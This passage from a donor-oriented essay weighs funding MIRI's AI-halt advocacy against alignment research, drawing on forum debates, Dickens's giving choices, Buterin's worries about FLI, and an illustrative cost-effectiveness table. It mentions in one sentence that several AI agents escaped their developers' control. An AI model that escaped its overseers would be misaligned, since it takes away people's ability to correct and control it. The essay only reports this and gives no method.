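Some of the evidence relates more directly to policy. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recall that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January. Yudkowsky and Soares also briefed Sanders. But MIRI itself reported that briefing and the earlier favourable remarks from members of Congress, and politicians are usually polite to people who brief them.

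MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that Yudkowsky's earlier *TIME* article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week in 2023 and led to questions at a White House press briefing. Reaching very large audiences with both an article and a book suggests some ability, since two successes are less likely than one to be luck.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without MIRI. During the same period, ChatGPT spread, a series of AI agents escaped their developers' control, and Coxon resigned. *The AI Doc*, a film about AI risk, sold around 80,000 cinema tickets in its first ten days, and MIRI's only part in making it was two staff interviews. Kokotajlo, who leads a separate group, gave the Senate a similar warning. The lawmakers' calls in September came a year after the book but days after Coxon's resignation. MIRI may have prepared some of them to take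 Coxon seriously, or they might have reacted just as strongly without ever hearing of MIRI.

Better measurement is possible. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions a survey of people's views before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard, and suggests that the talk changed some minds. A survey like this at least separates MIRI's effect from that of other news. To be useful to a funder, it would also need a follow-up with the same people months later, and participants who had not chosen to come to a talk about the book.

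### A donor's questions about results

Advocacy is hard to measure, so donors have to rely partly on MIRI's record of choosing projects. A commenter on the December 2025 appeal on the EA Forum raised this point and asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. The commenter suspected that MIRI hadn't provided one because of its policy of keeping research private.

Duncan Sabien, who worked at MIRI, answered that secrecy was not the reason. Sabien described two kinds of donors and said MIRI was really asking only one of them for money. Some donors want to buy a specific, known product, and Sabien thought they should give MIRI less. Others are content to fund a range of unusual experiments, most of which will fail, for an occasional great success. MIRI wanted the freedom to try things that each had a small chance of working, without having to justify each one exhaustively.

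The commenter was not satisfied and asked which projects had been the great successes, how MIRI could tell, which failures had been reasonable bets, and what this implied about future work. The commenter pointed out that many other organisations change their projects often and still answer such questions for donors.

Sabien then gave a personal view:

| Project | Sabien's verdict |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations team | A clear success at the time, with ideas that others have built on |
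| The book | A clear success |
| A research push in 2020 and 2021 | The right bet, but it produced essentially nothing |

Sabien added that projects go better when somebody owns them and has a clear vision, and that MIRI's estimates of a project's chances seemed fairly accurate. Sabien said MIRI first decides whether something is worth doing and then looks for the money. Sabien also said future projects would be too different from past ones for useful comparisons, except that the book showed MIRI could succeed at something new.

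This is a candid answer, and it is fair to warn some donors off. But a strategy that expects few successes especially needs a published record, because a single failure is almost no evidence against it. Suppose MIRI gives each of ten projects a 20% chance of success. It would expect about two to succeed, and all ten would fail roughly one time in ten. To judge whether MIRI chooses well, a donor would need to see all ten projects and the odds MIRI gave them beforehand. If its estimates are as accurate as Sabien believes, publishing old ones would be an easy way to persuade sceptical donors.

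It is unclear how MIRI defines success. Sabien counts the agent foundations programme as a success because other researchers took up its ideas, but MIRI's leaders parted with the team because they doubted it would deliver in time. If success requires delivering in time, the book's success is also still undecided.

Another commenter, Yarrow, objected to the argument donors were being asked to pay to spread. Yarrow doubted that Yudkowsky understood deep learning well, and quoted Clara Collier's complaint, in her review of the book, that MIRI's story had stayed the same while the technology changed completely. Sabien replied that MIRI's case had never depended on how people would build a powerful AI. On this view, any sufficiently capable system would be very hard to align, and one that developers trained without understanding it would be even harder.

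A third participant thought this reply defended a weaker claim than the book's. The weaker claim is that superintelligence is hard to make safe. The book claims that everyone will die, which seems to require a more detailed account of how real systems behave. A funder who finds only the weaker claim convincing can still support a halt, as Dickens does, but would be paying MIRI to make the stronger one.

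Early on, a supporter who welcomed the new strategy of MIRI (2024) also questioned whether staff probably recruited for their technical knowledge could turn to policy and outreach. The book has largely shown that they can do outreach. The evidence for policy is thinner, although the governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2026.

### Neglect, and Dickens's choice

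Dickens prefers advocacy even though he isn't very optimistic about it. In late 2025 he put the chance of extinction from AI at around 50% and wrote that he saw no feasible plan to reduce it, whether by a pause, regulation short of a pause, or alignment research. He called pause advocacy the least bad option and admitted that he had no strong argument for this. He was more confident that policy and advocacy were far more neglected than technical research, which favors funding them because neglected fields usually still have cheap and valuable work left to do.

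Spending since then supports his view on research. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. MIRI's whole budget is less than 1% of the 2026 figure.

But other groups also argue for limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, received about $500 million from one donation in 2021 and now works largely through political and cultural campaigns. Not all of its campaigns are for a halt, and it may have spent much of the money, but a funder should still count FLI's funding before concluding that advocacy is underfunded.

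In 2015, when MIRI did mathematics, Dickens ranked it second among the places he might donate. He made it a finalist in 2024, and in 2025 he gave it extra credit because he had liked it for ten years and expected to keep liking it. He put the book's launch at perhaps the 75th percentile of what he would have predicted. He was less enthusiastic about policy research than about advocacy, but he preferred MIRI's policy research to anybody else's. He thought MIRI asked which policies would prevent extinction, while most groups asked what they could publish that was new.

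His preference stayed the same across two quite different programmes, so it is perhaps better evidence that he trusts MIRI's people than that either programme has merit. A donor who trusts them in the same way has little reason to stop giving because the work changed.

Even so, Dickens planned to give his $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns to Congress. He knew of only one other American group that organised protests, and he had doubts about it. He thought nobody else was running letter-writing campaigns. PauseAI US was also small and had no support from professional grantmakers.

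Dickens's choice follows from his argument about neglect. If advocacy deserves money because it has little, the competent advocacy group with the least money has the best claim. Since Dickens wrote, Moskovitz and the anonymous donor have given MIRI $12.9 million, which strengthens the case for choosing a smaller group. MIRI's best reply is that small groups may lack its access and reputation, and that few of them could write a bestseller or draft a treaty.

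### Buterin and the Future of Life Institute

In a March 2026 post on X, Buterin expressed regret about how FLI, a different charity from MIRI, had changed after he gave to it (Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*).

In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin a huge number of its tokens without asking, so that they could advertise that he owned half the supply. The tokens rose to a paper value of more than $1 billion. Buterin sold what he could, gave some of the proceeds away, and split the remaining tokens between an Indian Covid relief fund and FLI. He expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for its share because the tokens had so few buyers, but it got about $500 million.

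FLI had shown him a plan that covered all the major risks to humanity, along with work on peace and on helping people reason better. He wrote that FLI later underwent "an internal pivot" and made cultural and political action its main method. By his account, FLI explained that AI was advancing quickly and that FLI had to counter the lobbying budgets of the big AI companies. MIRI also gives urgency as a reason for its own turn to advocacy.

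Buterin feared that this approach could become authoritarian. For example, FLI's main strategy against engineered diseases was to make AI models and DNA-making machines refuse dangerous requests. He thought people could easily get around such restrictions, and that campaigners would then call for a ban on open AI models and finally for one trusted company to dominate the world. He also pointed out that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, even though those agencies can be a source of the danger.

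He did praise FLI's declaration on "pro-human AI", which brought together conservatives, progressives and libertarians. He had also raised his worries with FLI privately several times before writing about them.

Buterin may not feel the same about MIRI. He chose to send MIRI its ether in 2021, and *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to Donate* lists that gift beside 13,292 ether for GiveWell. FLI raised more than 100 times as much from its tokens as MIRI's gift was worth. He thanked Soares and Tallinn, among others, for comments on his 2023 essay. MIRI's governance team also rejects the outcome he seems to fear most, in which one country or company takes control of AI.

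Buterin and MIRI may still disagree about the means. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (5 December 2026) describes him as favouring international oversight, which fits MIRI's programme. It also describes him as favouring open access to models and defences spread among many people. A worldwide halt would probably have to restrict open models, since nobody can recall a model after its release. A halt would also give monitoring powers to the states whose security agencies he distrusts.

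The lesson for other funders is that a campaign can offend people who share its goal. If a research programme fails, its donors lose some money, but donors to a political campaign may find they have paid for something they believe makes the world worse.

### Whether the warnings could backfire

Advocacy can also harden the opposition. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) accused Anthropic of amplifying fear of AI to bend regulation in its favour. MIRI is less open to this charge because it sells no AI, but readers who start to see talk of extinction as a corporate trick may stop listening to MIRI too. Bannon's endorsement of the book suggests that this hasn't happened across the American right.

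Yudkowsky's reputation carries some risk. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* describes him as one of the most controversial figures in the debate, partly because he has called for governments to be willing to strike rogue data centres. Enforcing a halt this way could start a war. Open Philanthropy worried in 2016 that MIRI's manner was putting researchers off the whole subject.

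In an interview for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky conceded that the warning might turn some people off, but said that someone had to say what was actually happening and see how the world responded. This is a reasonable answer if MIRI is right about the danger and other people are understating it. It is less convincing to a funder who thinks the danger is serious but much smaller than MIRI believes, because that funder would be paying for a warning they consider exaggerated.

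### Risk reduced per dollar

This example uses invented numbers to help show which disagreements matter most. Suppose a funder has $10 million to give and compares what the money would add in each field, measured in percentage points.

| Invented input | Research | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of success | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Extinction risk that success would remove | 40 | 40 |
| Risk reduced | 0.020 | 0.040 |
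| Increase in the chance of a harmful backlash | 0 | 0.10 |
| Extinction risk that a backlash would add | – | 10 |
| Risk increased | 0 | 0.010 |
| Net reduction | 0.020 | 0.030 |

Spending the money on research raises the chance that somebody solves alignment in time by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. A solution would remove 40 points of risk, so research lowers the risk by 0.020 points. The same calculation for advocacy gives 0.040 points, or 0.030 after subtracting 0.010 for the chance of a backlash. Per million dollars, research lowers the risk by 0.002 points and advocacy by 0.003, which is 50% more.

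The result reverses if the advocacy money raises the chance of a halt by slightly less. At 0.075 points instead of 0.10, advocacy and research are equal, and at 0.07, advocacy achieves 0.018 points and does worse than research. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 0.10 from 0.07, or even from 0.01. Doubling the chance of a backlash would also make them equal, as would raising the effect of the research money to 0.075 points.

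The table leaves out the overall chance of a halt. A funder could think a halt fairly likely and still give to research, expecting governments to act whatever MIRI does. Another could think a halt very unlikely and give to MIRI because so few others are trying to bring one about. The same reasoning applies to research, so MIRI's belief that alignment will probably not succeed in time doesn't determine where the next dollar should go.

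Neglect matters because it affects how much extra money can do. An additional $10 million is less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year, but more than MIRI spends in a year. This is a reason to expect the money to have a larger effect at MIRI, as long as MIRI has good uses for it. After the gifts of early 2026, the same logic is a reason to expect less from the next $10 million than from the last.

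The example treats the two fields as separate, which understates the value of both. If a halt gave researchers 20 more years, money that had kept good research groups together would be worth far more than the table suggests.

### Who should switch, split or stop

Funders should switch to advocacy if they gave to prevent extinction, think a halt would be good, and believe extra money can still do more for the chances of a halt than for the prospects of research. The case is strongest for those whose research money would go to projects that Coefficient Giving would otherwise fund. Funders who switch don't have to choose MIRI, but they have good reason to do so if they trust its leaders and accept bets they can't easily check. Those who care most about how neglected a group is should look at smaller groups first, as Dickens did.

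A supporter who switches to funding the advocacy could wait a year to see what MIRI does with its reserves. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to an organisation than money in two years, because hiring and planning take time. But MIRI already has the reserves to hire, so the supporter would lose little by waiting.

Splitting makes most sense for large funders, because their first few million dollars in each field can pay for the best opportunities and later millions do less good. SFF already splits its money, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names it and Coefficient Giving among that research group's main backers. A $1,000 gift is too small to use up the best opportunities in either field, so a donor giving that much who thinks advocacy is somewhat better should generally give it all to advocacy, even if they are quite unsure.

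Some funders should stop giving to MIRI. The case is clearest for those who think a halt to AI development would do more harm than good, followed by those who trusted MIRI's judgment about mathematics but not about politics. Donors who need to see what each gift achieved should probably stop too, as Sabien more or less told them.

Funders who leave MIRI can still support alignment research. Resolution has one funder for now and plans to seek others once it can show results. Coefficient Giving is limited mainly by staff time, not money, so it is likely to miss some small projects that deserve support. A donor who knows a few researchers well, including those who left MIRI in 2024, may be able to find such a project before Coefficient Giving's staff do.
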